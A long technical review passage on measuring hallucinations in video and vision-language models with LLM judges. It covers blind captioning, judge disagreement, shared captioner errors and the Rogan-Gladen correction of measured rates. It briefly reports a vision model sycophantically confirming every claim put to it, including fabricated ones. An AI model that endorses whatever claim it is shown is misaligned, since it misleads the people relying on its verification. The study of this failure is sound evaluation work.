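Suppose a description has ten sentences: four supported actions in the right order, three supported visual descriptions, and three unsupported sentences. The cost is 3 and the maximum is $(10-4)+0.1\times 6=6.6$, so the score is about 45%. This is higher than the 30% of sentences that failed because the supported actions add little to the maximum. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model that Rawal and colleagues tested, scored 41%, which does not mean that two in every five of its sentences were false. Order penalties made up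 no more than about 4% of any model's total.

To find omissions, Rawal and colleagues swap the two texts. Each sentence of the human caption becomes a claim, and the judge checks whether the model's description supports it. The "not mentioned" label causes much less trouble in this direction, because a description that doesn't mention the slicing of the fruit has omitted it.

Scoring hallucinations and omissions separately showed that some models avoided hallucinations largely by leaving things out. The test covered 23 models, all from early 2025 or before. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination score of 45%, close to the best, but its omission score was 85%, against about 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all the models, however, those that hallucinated more also tended to omit more, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores.

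### Looking elsewhere when the reference is silent

A match with a reference is much stronger evidence than a failure to match. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a judge that compared answers to short factual questions in text with lists of reference answers. Across 624 answers with human labels, the judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones. Most of the rejected right answers had incomplete reference lists.

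The grader FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains a serious false statement about the thing asked. If the answer matches no reference, FactForm checks it against a short factual note compiled from Wikipedia. A language model prepares this note from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. Blind captioning has the same purpose in video. FactForm relies on the judge's own knowledge only when the answer matches no reference and the note doesn't cover it. In that case, an uncertain verdict gets half marks.

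Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people had checked against the facts. The error figures below are the average distance between each grader's score and the correct score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the best of the eight conventional graders they tried, a judge that saw only the references and gave a yes/no verdict.

| Average error | Reference-only judge | FactForm |
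|---|---|---|
| On wrong answers (too lenient) | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| On right answers (too strict) | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Mean of the two | 0.112 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejected far fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. Its advantage came from cases the references had missed. On answers that the dataset labeled as matching the references, the reference-only judge had a lower mean error, 0.192 against 0.244. FactForm also lost its advantage when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grading model, with a mean error no lower than that of the reference-only judges.

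A similar design for video would accept claims that the caption supports and check claims it doesn't mention against the footage. This second check would cover the kettle, at least if it included sound. Feng and colleagues tested only short answers in English, with Wikipedia as the second source, so the idea is untested for captions. A caption is also a less trustworthy reference than a list of accepted answers, because a model may have written it and misread the footage.

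### Which model should assign the labels?

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) compared three ways of checking claims about a video. (This single-author paper is separate from the text experiments by Kumar and colleagues.) The system under test, GroundedVQA, answers questions about a video and attaches a timestamp to each claim. A small vision-language model first captions one frame every five seconds. For each question, the system retrieves the five captions closest to it in meaning, and a small chat model drafts a list of claims from them. A verifier then returns to the frame at each claim's timestamp and decides whether to flag the claim.

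The only video was *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute cartoon about a rabbit and some squirrels. Kumar wrote 12 questions. Five were factual, five had a false premise, such as the colour of a car when there is no car, and two were about the beginning or end of the film. The chat model drafted 40 claims in reply, and every verifier checked the same 40.

| Verifier | Claims flagged |
|---|---|
| Vision model sees the frame and the claim | 0 of 40 |
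| Blind caption, then the chat model with a strict prompt | 40 of 40 |
| Blind caption, then the chat model with a softer prompt | 0 of 40 |
| Blind caption, then an entailment model | 12 of 40 |

In the first design, the vision model received a frame and a claim and had to say whether the frame supported the claim. It said yes every time, even to the claim that the car in the video was blue, and its reasons only restated the claims. Kumar attributes this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the prompt suggests, and concludes from inspecting the frames that the model was not using the image at all.

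The second design used blind captioning. The vision model described the frame without seeing the claim, and the chat model compared that caption with the claim. With a strict prompt, the chat model rejected every claim, including one about a squirrel because the caption had "squirrel character". When Kumar asked it to tolerate paraphrase, it accepted every claim, including fabricated ones.

The third design kept the blind caption and replaced the chat model with a small entailment model. The verifier also checked the neighbouring sampled frames if the first one didn't support the claim, and flagged the claim if none of them did. Its labels were much more informative:

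| Type of question | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| False premise | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Beginning or end of the film | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The verifier caught 11 of the 14 claims drafted for false-premise questions and flagged none of the factual ones. Kumar checked the other three by hand and found they were true. For example, when asked about a human character, the chat model replied that the character was peeking out from behind a rock. That was accurate for the frame, although no human appears in the film. The reported catch rate of 79% may therefore understate how well the verifier did.

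Seven of the 11 catches were labelled "not mentioned", so a lenient rule would have caught only four. The vision model had described what was in the frame without saying that there was no car. The same pattern appears in ARGUS for the same reason.

The questions about the beginning and end exposed a different limit. Retrieval by meaning ignores position, so a question about the opening could bring up a frame from anywhere in the film. The chat model then described that frame accurately, and the verifier passed the claim because it was true of the video, even though it was the wrong answer to the question.

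The results come from a tiny sample of one cartoon, 12 questions and 40 claims. One of the paper's tables gives the entailment model an overall flag rate of 0.68, but another shows it flagging 12 of 40 claims, a rate of 0.30. The second figure is probably right because it fits the label counts above. The count of zero false accusations assumes that claims drafted in reply to "factual" questions were true, but "factual" describes the question, and the claim could still have been wrong.

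A more basic concern is that the claims and the evidence came from the same vision model. The chat model never saw the video. It wrote its claims from the vision model's captions, and the verifier then compared those claims with a new caption by the same vision model, of the same frame or one close to it. The wording would be similar, and any misreading could appear in both. An evaluated model that watches the video itself would use its own wording and details. Kumar and colleagues' results on summaries suggest that an untuned entailment model would then wrongly flag many more claims as hallucinations.

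The chat model's failure is also weak evidence about other models. It had 3 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form on a laptop. Kumar argues that the problem is the type of model, not its size, but did not test a larger one. GPT-4o did the same kind of labelling for ARGUS, and people mostly agreed with its labels. The finding about the first design is the most likely to hold up. It is a reason not to show a weak vision model a claim and ask for confirmation, though capable video judges may behave quite differently.

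### One overall score or many small checks

A judge can skip the claims altogether, read the whole answer beside the caption and give a single score. This is simpler, but the score can depend heavily on the judge. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for describing video with sound, gave identical descriptions to three judges under three scoring methods:

| Judge | One overall score | Questions about details | Structured scoring |
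|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.24 | 61.17 | 56.82 |
| GPT-4o | 83.08 | 53.49 | 58.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.92 | 56.57 | 57.60 |

Judges reading the same text gave overall scores ranging from 71 to 94. A team that changed judges between evaluations could mistake the difference for a large improvement in its model. When the judges instead checked details through set questions, the spread fell to about 8 points, and under structured scoring it was less than 2.

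Structured scoring requires the evaluated model to write a list instead of prose. The list covers the people, objects and scenes in the video, the camera shots, and the sounds and speech, with times and cross-references. A program rejects invalid entries, such as a shot that refers to a person the model never listed, and pairs the rest with entries in the reference annotation. For example, it pairs two shots only if they overlap in time by at least 30% of their combined span, and two lines of dialogue only if they share enough words. A language model helps pair people and objects.

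The judge then compares content one matched pair at a time. For people, scenes and actions, it checks how much of the annotation the model's entry covers and how much of the entry the annotation supports. In one example, a man is using a leaf blower, and a model adds that he is wearing protective eyewear. The second check lowers the score for this unsupported detail, which a judge reading a fluent paragraph might have missed.

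The scores are stable partly because the program, rather than the judge, settles questions of timing and cross-reference by fixed rules. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, since all three judges share any mistakes in the annotation. The method also tests whether a model can produce the required format. The researchers left specialised captioning models out of the main comparison because their training on ordinary prose made them poor at following that format.

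True facts missing from the annotation are still a problem in *OmniCapBench*. Its stated policy is to give them no credit and no strict penalty, and to log them for later inspection. But the scoring program cannot distinguish a true fact from an invented one if the annotation contains neither, and elsewhere the paper counts unsupported extra events as precision errors. A model could therefore lose points for mentioning a real kettle that the annotation omits.

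The choice of judge still has some influence on the results when events are checked one by one. Lee and colleagues ran their whole evaluation twice, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 or more over all the measures combined, but Gemini marked a smaller share of events as hallucinated for all 15 models. For LLaVA-OneVision, the share was 27.8% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with Gemini.

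Changing the judge could even reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. GPT-4o found at least one hallucination in 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions and 49% of its own. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the figures were 48% and 41%, so each judge rated the other company's model as more reliable. Comparing hallucination rates across papers is risky unless the judge, the prompt and the rule for unmentioned claims are the same.

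## Who writes the caption, and what should it contain?

The caption in the kitchen example called a lemon a lime and left out the kettle. Real captions also contain errors and omissions, and which is more common depends on who wrote the caption and how long it is.

### People, models and existing text

People write the most accurate descriptions of video, according to *Vript*, but the work is slow because an annotator has to go through the whole recording and write down every detail. Many datasets save labour by using less detailed captions. Captions in MSR-VTT, a human-annotated set of 10,000 clips, average 9.3 words. A judge given "A woman slices a lemon in a kitchen" could check a model's claim about the lemon, but not claims about an apron, a kettle or a dog. Short human captions therefore typically fail by leaving things out. For its own hallucination test, *Vript* uses two separate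 descriptions of each video, each about 250 words long.

A strong model can write much more. *Vript* used GPT-4V to describe more than 420,000 clips at about 145 words each. But models are more prone to invent details, especially when the pictures don't make clear what something is. In one scene a cook adds something from a squeeze bottle, and only the narration identifies the ingredients as mayonnaise and mustard. *Vript* therefore gave GPT-4V the video's title and a transcript of the voice-over, which the paper says "greatly reduces the hallucinations". In a captioning model trained on the results, adding the voice-over raised precision only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

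People can also correct what a model has written, and the work this takes depends on how much of it they read. For the benchmark in *Omni-Captioner*, people reviewed all 70,200 test items that a model had drawn from machine-written descriptions. A reviewer might instead check only a few hundred captions out of many thousands. Shi and colleagues found that correcting references for text can help even a strong judge. But a reviewer who starts from a draft will probably notice a wrong statement more readily than a missing one, so omissions may remain.

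Existing text is the easiest source to obtain, but it was usually produced for another purpose. *Vript* notes that subtitles rarely describe the picture precisely, and speakers have little reason to mention what everyone can see. A narrated summary of a film is more useful because the narrator describes events.

### Captions of twelve words

Vision-language models sometimes answer a question about an image they never received, an error researchers call a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline such questions and gave a judge very short captions to count the mirages that remained. They tested the models on still images, including some video frames.

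Each question came in four versions: with its correct image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's chest X-ray), and with a wrong image from a different field. The judge, GPT-5.5, received the question, which version it was, the model's response and a caption of every image the model had actually received. The judge read only text, although the paper calls it "image-aware".

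A caption of the intended image would have misled the judge. Given a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, one model answered that it was in the upper right quadrant. That answer would sound reasonable to a judge reading a caption of the intended scan, but a caption of the black image makes it clear that the answer was invented. A caption of the scan could also make an accurate reply look like a hallucination, for example if the model received a photograph of a whiteboard and described a whiteboard.

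The judge answered four yes-or-no questions, or probes, about each response:

1. Does it give a substantive answer?
2. Does it state that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it cannot answer from this image?
3. If the image is unrelated, is the response about what the image actually shows?
4. Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were visible?

When the image was black or wrong, a response counted as a mirage if the answer to the fourth probe was yes. If that answer was no, the response still counted as a mirage unless the answer to the second or third probe was yes. Responses to the correct image could not count as mirages. For those, the judge recorded whether the model had answered, hedged or declined.

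The study used 19,340 captions. The 4,751 black images shared one fixed caption, and Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the other 14,589. Each was a noun phrase of at most twelve words, giving the type of image and its main subject. The instructions ruled out findings, diagnoses and any text read from the image. A phrase like "frontal chest X-ray of an adult" lets the judge tell whether a response is about that image, and gives the captioner few chances to make a mistake.

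The captioner never received the benchmark's own question or answer for an image, but for 8,071 captions it did receive up to eight other questions about the same image, with their answers, as clues to what the image showed. An error in those answers could pass into the caption. A string check found that 2,332 captions, or 16% of those the model wrote, repeated an answer to some question about the image. Ahmed and colleagues kept these captions because the answer is often just the subject of the image. For example, it is hard to caption a picture of beer bottles without answering "What type of drink is this?"

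One of the researchers compared 300 captions with their images. Many images appeared more than once, so this review covered 1,063 captions, 16 of which needed correction. The judge received the other 13,526 as the model wrote them. An error rate of about 1.5% is encouraging, though captions with so little detail should rarely be wrong.

Most captions were unreviewed, and the captioner came from the same Qwen family as several of the evaluated models. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the judging with the images in place of the captions, on 12,000 responses from four versions of one model. The verdict was the same in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was 99.8% for black images, 98.3% for wrong images from another field and 95.5% for wrong images from the same field. The last figure is probably lowest because a short phrase can fit two X-rays equally well. So the captions left out little that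 this judge needed, but the same model judged both times and could have repeated its mistakes.

### Did people agree with the judge?

To check the judge's verdicts, two annotators labelled 420 responses to black and wrong images. They saw the question, the images and the response, but not the verdict or which version of the model wrote the response. A third person settled their 99 disagreements. The sample deliberately included many cases on which two automatic judges had disagreed, so the researchers reweighted the results to match how often such cases normally occur.

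They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge with captions scored 0.628 against the human labels, not far below the 0.71 that the two annotators scored against each other. A judge that read only the response scored 0.468 against the human labels.

Most of its mistakes, however, were false alarms. It caught 95.7% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage labels. It labeled 39.0% of responses as mirages, compared with 24.6% for people. Agreement was high on black images (0.91), lower on wrong images from the same field (0.60) and poor on wrong images from another field (0.37).

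The captions are probably not the main cause of the disagreement between the judge and the human annotators, since the judge gave nearly the same verdicts when it had the images. Much of the disagreement comes from incoherent responses. The annotators labeled these separately, while the judge's rule was to count a response as a mirage if it neither admitted the problem nor described the image. When Ahmed and colleagues also counted incoherent responses as mirages in the human labels, the judge's kappa rose to 0.837.

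This difference matters when comparing models. The annotators checked five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed in whether and when they had been trained in each of two skills, matching images to questions and declining to answer.

| Version of the model | Mirages, by human labels | Mirages, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Matching only | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| Declining only | 14.8% | 15.5% |
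| Matching, then declining (the proposed method) | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| Declining, then matching | 22.4% | 51.4% |

The paper's main text says that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but these figures from its appendix show that the ranking changes. People ranked the original model worst, while the judge ranked two others below it. Both of those had matching as their last stage of training, and they may have produced the most incoherent text. The paper's most important comparison, between the original and the proposed method, gives much the same result with either the human labels or the judge's.

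The method lowered the mirage rate, as counted by the judge, in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The rates ranged from 45% to 88% before training and from 3% to 18% after, though these are probably overestimates. The trained models also refused more questions about proper images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share of these questions refused rose from 2.6% to 14.8%.

### Longer captions hold more detail and more invention

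A judge can recognize a chest X-ray from a twelve-word caption, but it needs a longer one to check details, such as five claims about a kitchen. Longer captions usually contain more mistakes. *Omni-Captioner* reports that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions of video with sound grew longer, they covered a larger share of the true details, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. The researchers call this "co-growth".

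Their fill-in-the-blank benchmark tests different captioning models by asking a language model to fill in 30 details per clip from the caption alone. For each detail, the language model chooses from the right answer, three wrong ones and "not given". The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Captioner | Right | Wrong | Not given | Wrong, as a share of details given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
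| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 12.9% | 1.9% | 85.1% | 13% |
| video-SALMONN 2-7B | 33.6% | 4.9% | 61.5% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 4.1% | 56.9% | 10% |
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 53.5% | 8.8% | 37.7% | 14% |

Omni-Captioner-7B, which the researchers trained, supplied about four times as many correct details as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and more than four times as many wrong ones. Its details were about as reliable individually, but because there were more of them, a judge using its captions would find many more true claims confirmed and also encounter many more false statements. Even these captions left out more than a third of the details, in clips that averaged only 34 seconds. The true error rates are probably higher, because the test cannot count invented objects that don't correspond to a blank.

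*Vript* offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the length of one model's descriptions. When the model described five scenes instead of two, recall rose from 40.9% to 57.5% and precision fell from 75.8% to 71.4%. That tradeoff seems good, but it worsens as scenes are added. Going from four scenes to five raised recall by 1.7 points and lowered precision by 0.9 points. Some of the measured drop in precision may not reflect errors, because longer descriptions also contain more true details that the reference lacks.

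More computation can improve the trade-off between detail and accuracy. *Omni-Captioner* describes a method called Omni-Detective, in which a language model questions other models about a clip it cannot see or hear itself. It also uses tools that recognize speech and on-screen text, and it compares the replies over as many as ten rounds. The share of correct details kept rising with more rounds, while the share of wrong ones fell until about the fifth or sixth round and then levelled off. More rounds evidently don't remove some errors, perhaps because several of the tools make the same mistake.

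### Facts from film recaps

In *MovieRecapsQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues used detailed descriptions that people had already written for YouTube recap videos. These videos retell a film in about eleven minutes, with a narrator speaking over silent clips. The researchers collected recaps of 60 films and checked by hand that each matched its film. GPT-4.1 then extracted short factual statements from the transcribed narration and wrote questions based on them, producing 8,231 questions and 16,462 facts, an average of two per question.

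The evaluated model receives the silent clip and the film's subtitles for the same scenes, but not the narration. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the question, the subtitles, the facts behind the question and the claims in the model's answer. It scores the answer from 0 to 5 for factuality, meaning how well the facts support its claims, and again for relevance.

The questions come from the facts, so the judge always has evidence relevant to the question. It has little evidence about anything else, such as a broken lamp in the background. A narrator telling a story may also include names and motives that a viewer of a one-minute clip could not know. Shaar and colleagues removed identifying details such as character names from the questions, partly because the dialogue often doesn't mention them, but the facts can still include information that a viewer couldn't get from the clip.

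To validate the scores, five people answered 118 of the questions under the same conditions as the models. Their answers averaged 4.01 for factuality, and the best of the five answers to each question averaged 4.59. The seven models scored between 2.96 and 3.99. An existing judge that compared answers with a single reference gave people an average of 0.98 out of 3, no higher than the weakest model's score. The judge with facts therefore ranks people and models more believably.

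This is still weak validation, because a believable ordering doesn't show that the judge was right about any particular answer. The best model almost tied with the average person, but the models were scored on all the questions and the people on only 118. The best of five answers would also beat the average if the scores were partly noise. If the scores are sound, they are a reason to be cautious about human captions, since one person who watches a short clip can miss or misreport things that another gets right.

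Proprietary models scored higher for factuality without the video, by 0.73 points on questions that depended mainly on what the clip showed. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the frames distracted the models. The judge had all the dialogue but only a couple of facts about the scene, so it may also have penalized true visual details. Open models' scores barely rose without the video, which suggests that this bias explains at most part of the gain.

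### What a caption needs

A captioner that sees the answer under test may confirm it, as the small vision model in Kumar's cartoon experiment did with all 40 claims. Writing the captions before any model answers avoids this. Hiding the question may also help, since "What is the dog doing?" could prompt a captioner to invent a dog. Kumar's experiment tested hiding the claim directly, but on a tiny scale. Ahmed and colleagues hid both the question and the answer but did not measure the effect.

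**The caption should contain only what the evaluated model could see or hear.** If a model receives only silent frames and guesses that a kettle is whistling, a caption that mentions the whistle will make the guess look like an observation. *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long videos, gives its judge a detailed description of the picture, speech and sound. Some of the models it scores receive only the picture or only the sound, so they can get credit for a lucky guess about the other. Ahmed and colleagues matched each caption to the model's input, but did not test mismatched captions. The nearest evidence comes from text, where Kumar and colleagues' judge reported far more errors in error-free answers when it was given the wrong source document.

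**The caption should cover in detail whatever the questions ask about.** This requirement has the most experimental support. Zhou and colleagues found that captions written without the question in mind helped a judge much less than reference answers did. In Kumar and colleagues' text experiments, a judge needed only the few source sentences closest to each claim.

A general description of a video can leave a model less accurate than no description at all. Goel and colleagues had a text model answer multiple-choice questions using machine-written captions of the picture and sound. It got 33.1% right, compared with 37.5% when it had only the questions and the ten options. The test's design may explain part of the drop. Four of the nine wrong options described real events from elsewhere in the video, so a caption could easily mention those events and omit the right one.

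Giving the captioner the questions would help it choose details, but could also suggest things that aren't there. Shaar and colleagues avoid that risk by writing the questions from the description, which limits the questions to what the narrator chose to mention.

**The caption should be explicit about uncertainty.** If the kitchen caption had read "slices a citrus fruit, possibly a lime", a judge could have left the lemon undecided instead of marking it as contradicted. *Omni-Captioner* partly discourages such wording in its prompts. It warns the questioning model that its observers make mistakes, but tells the observers, "There is no room for error, uncertainty, or personal bias." The captions in Ahmed and colleagues' study mostly leave out doubtful details, which works only when the judge doesn't need them. Neither study compared captions with and without expressions of doubt, so it is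 unclear whether a judge would use "possibly" sensibly or treat it as support for almost any claim.

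## What happens when the caption is wrong?

A mistake in the caption affects the verdict differently depending on what the evaluated model claims. A judge can also reach a wrong verdict from a correct caption if it doesn't believe it. This gives three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Caption | Claim under test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge follows a false caption | "slices a lime" | "slices a lemon" | False accusation |
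| The captioner and the evaluated model share a mistake | "slices a lime" | "slices a lime" | Miss |
| The judge overrides a correct caption | "slices a lemon with a ruler" | "slices a lemon with a ruler" | False accusation |

The fruit is a lemon in every row, as in the kitchen clip. In the last row, we assume that the woman really did use a ruler and that the judge found this too odd to believe. A caption attached to the wrong video is an extreme case of a false caption. In Kumar and colleagues' text experiments, a mix-up of this kind led to many more complaints about error-free answers.

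### Does the judge trust the caption or its own beliefs?

Research on this question seems to conflict. On still images, models often rely too much on text. *Words or Vision* (2025) gave models a picture and text that contradicted it, and they usually followed the text more than half the time. Open models were more prone to this than proprietary ones. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) supplied wrong captions with images, and most of the resulting failures came from models treating the caption as true. Both papers tested models that were answering questions, not judging answers, but a video judge might also follow a false caption, even with the frames in its input.

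*Judging Against the Reference* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for text: judges disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers took about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. They also prepared two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the correct reference and one the false reference. A judge that graded strictly by the reference would accept whichever answer matched it.

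Some of the false references were random answers of the right type, so a question about a goalkeeper might be paired with the name of someone who never played football. Others were plausible, such as the name of a different goalkeeper. The researchers kept only false references that none of their thirteen judges accepted as correct. The results below are for three of those judges on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

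| Judge | False reference | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Random | 64.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Plausible | 73.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 97.0% | 99.6% |

The last column supports the paper's conclusion for GPT-4o, which usually rejected a false answer even when it matched a random reference. But GPT-4o also rejected more than nine in ten true answers because they differed from the reference. This would make sense if GPT-4o accepted an answer only when both the reference and the model's own knowledge supported it. When the reference is false, the true answer conflicts with the reference and the false answer conflicts with the model's knowledge, so GPT-4o would reject both.

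So the findings on images and text are compatible. A judge's own knowledge can stop it from accepting a false claim, but does much less to stop it from rejecting a true claim when the caption is false. When given random references, GPT-4o accepted the true answer only 8% of the time and Qwen-2.5-72B 35% of the time. GPT-5 followed the reference in nearly every case. The paper counts this as success because it tests whether judges follow the reference, but in a hallucination test, a judge that always follows the caption can be no more accurate than the caption.

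*Judging Against the Reference* found that judges overrode references less when the facts in question change quickly, and more when the false reference named someone famous. A judge reading a caption will usually have weaker beliefs about the answer than those judges did. It may have learned in training who played the Elephant Man, but it has no way to tell which fruit a stranger sliced in a clip it hasn't seen. I therefore don't expect a judge to reject a caption that wrongly says "slices a lime" very often.

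A judge is more likely to override a correct caption when the footage is unusual, as with the ruler. The paper's closest test of this used questions that a judge had answered incorrectly. The judge graded other answers to these questions twice, once with the correct answer as the reference and once with its own, and was about equally accurate both times. So there was little sign that judges favored their own answers over a correct reference. Perhaps a judge has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, or recognizes the right answer when it reads it.

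Instructions can change how much a judge relies on the reference instead of its own knowledge. Random false references lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy on NQ-Open by 37.3 points, and telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 40.3 points on NQ-Open, and from 48.7 to 66.2 on science questions. But a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost only 7 points on NQ-Open, compared with 29 for the ordinary version. With captions, an instruction to trust only the text would keep the judge from overruling the caption about the woman with the ruler, but it would also make the judge more likely to follow "slices a lime".

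### A judge that relies on its own answer

When a model writes the caption and then judges with it, errors in the caption can make its judgments wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a text version of this setup, in which eleven judge models answered questions and then used their own answers as references when grading three other models.

The researchers measured how strongly a judge's success at answering a question was linked to its success at grading an answer to it, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), after controlling for whether the graded answer was correct. Without the self-written reference, the link was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With it, the link rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33, meaning that a judge's grading was more likely to succeed or fail along with its own answer.

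Whether this helps depends on how often the judge is right. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step grading only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets. They also warn that a judge may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong answer. By the same reasoning, writing a caption first should help a judge that sees the footage accurately and hurt one that often misreads it.

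### When the captioner and the evaluated model share a mistake

When the claim and the caption contain the same mistake, they agree, so nothing prompts anyone to check. This makes a shared mistake harder to notice than a false accusation of hallucination. How often mistakes are shared depends on whether models tend to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

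| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

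They then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that produced it, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. This effect was larger when both models came from the same company. Each key also understated the accuracy of more accurate models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

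A caption could distort a comparison in the same way. If an older model wrote a benchmark's captions and misidentified a lemon, a newer model that correctly identifies it would score lower than one that repeats the mistake. It is unclear how large this effect is in video, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a free description can be wrong in many more ways. Errors in the leaderboards' answer keys could also make accurate models appear to share mistakes. Still, captioners and the models being evaluated may well misidentify a blurry object in the same way.

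### How caption errors change the measured rate

An example with invented numbers shows how these failures combine. Suppose an evaluated model makes 2,000 claims, of which 10% are false. The caption supports or contradicts 70% of the claims. Among those, it wrongly contradicts 5% of the true ones and supports 10% of the false ones because it contains the same mistake. The judge makes no errors when comparing the claims with the caption.

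| What the caption does | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 1,197 | 14 |
| Contradicts the claim | 63 | 126 |
| Does not mention it | 540 | 60 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 |

Under the strict rule, which counts unmentioned claims as hallucinations, the judge flags 789 claims, a rate of 39.45%. Most of this excess comes from what the caption leaves out. A longer caption would let the judge check more claims but would probably also contain more mistakes.

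Under the lenient rule, which counts only contradictions, the judge flags 189 claims, which gives a hallucination rate of 9.45%. This is close to the true rate of 10% only because the 63 incorrect flags, a third of the total, nearly offset the 74 of 200 hallucinations that the judge misses.

These errors would not cancel out for every model. With the same caption errors, the lenient rule would report 15.4% for a model whose true rate was 20% and 4.7% for one whose true rate was 2%, so a tenfold difference would look like a threefold one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges generally overstate low rates and understate high ones.

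*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gives a real example from questions about solar cells. With reference answers, the judge Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of correct answers and accepted 10.3% of wrong ones. Its verdicts gave an accuracy of 25.2%, although only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Most answers were wrong, so the wrong ones it accepted outnumbered the correct ones it rejected.

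### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can remove this bias. The catch rate is the share of false claims that the judge flags, and the false accusation rate is the share of true claims that it flags. The measured rate combines the two:

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{catch rate}\times\text{true rate}+\text{false accusation rate}\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

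Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{false accusation rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false accusation rate}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the strict rule has a catch rate of 93% and a false accusation rate of 33.5%, while the lenient rule has rates of 63% and 3.5%. The formula turns both measured rates into the right answer:

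$$\frac{0.3945-0.335}{0.93-0.335}=\frac{0.0945-0.035}{0.63-0.035}=0.10$$

The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which flagged claims are true, so it doesn't help anyone fix a particular answer or train a model on the verdicts.

It also requires a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. When the catch rate is barely above the false accusation rate, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in either rate can change the result greatly.

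Another problem arises when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number however many hallucinations the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions, had this problem when its judge reported no failures in the main batch. Only independent human labels could then put a limit on the true failure rate.

### When the compared models have different error rates

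Teams often estimate a judge's error rates on one set of answers and apply them to another. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used estimated error rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two comments about a scientific paper were similar. The data used to estimate those rates included no pairs of comments by two human reviewers. The researchers assumed that the rates also applied to such pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

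Captions give us a clear reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose a second model also has a true hallucination rate of 10% but describes finer details, so the caption settles only 50% of its claims. Everything else in the example stays the same.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured, strict rule | 39.45% | 56.75% |
| Measured, lenient rule | 9.45% | 6.75% |
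| Strict rate, corrected with the first model's error rates | 10% | 39% |

The strict rule penalizes the second model for its detail, while the lenient rule rewards it. Correcting both models' strict rates with the first model's error rates widens a false gap from 17 points to 29.

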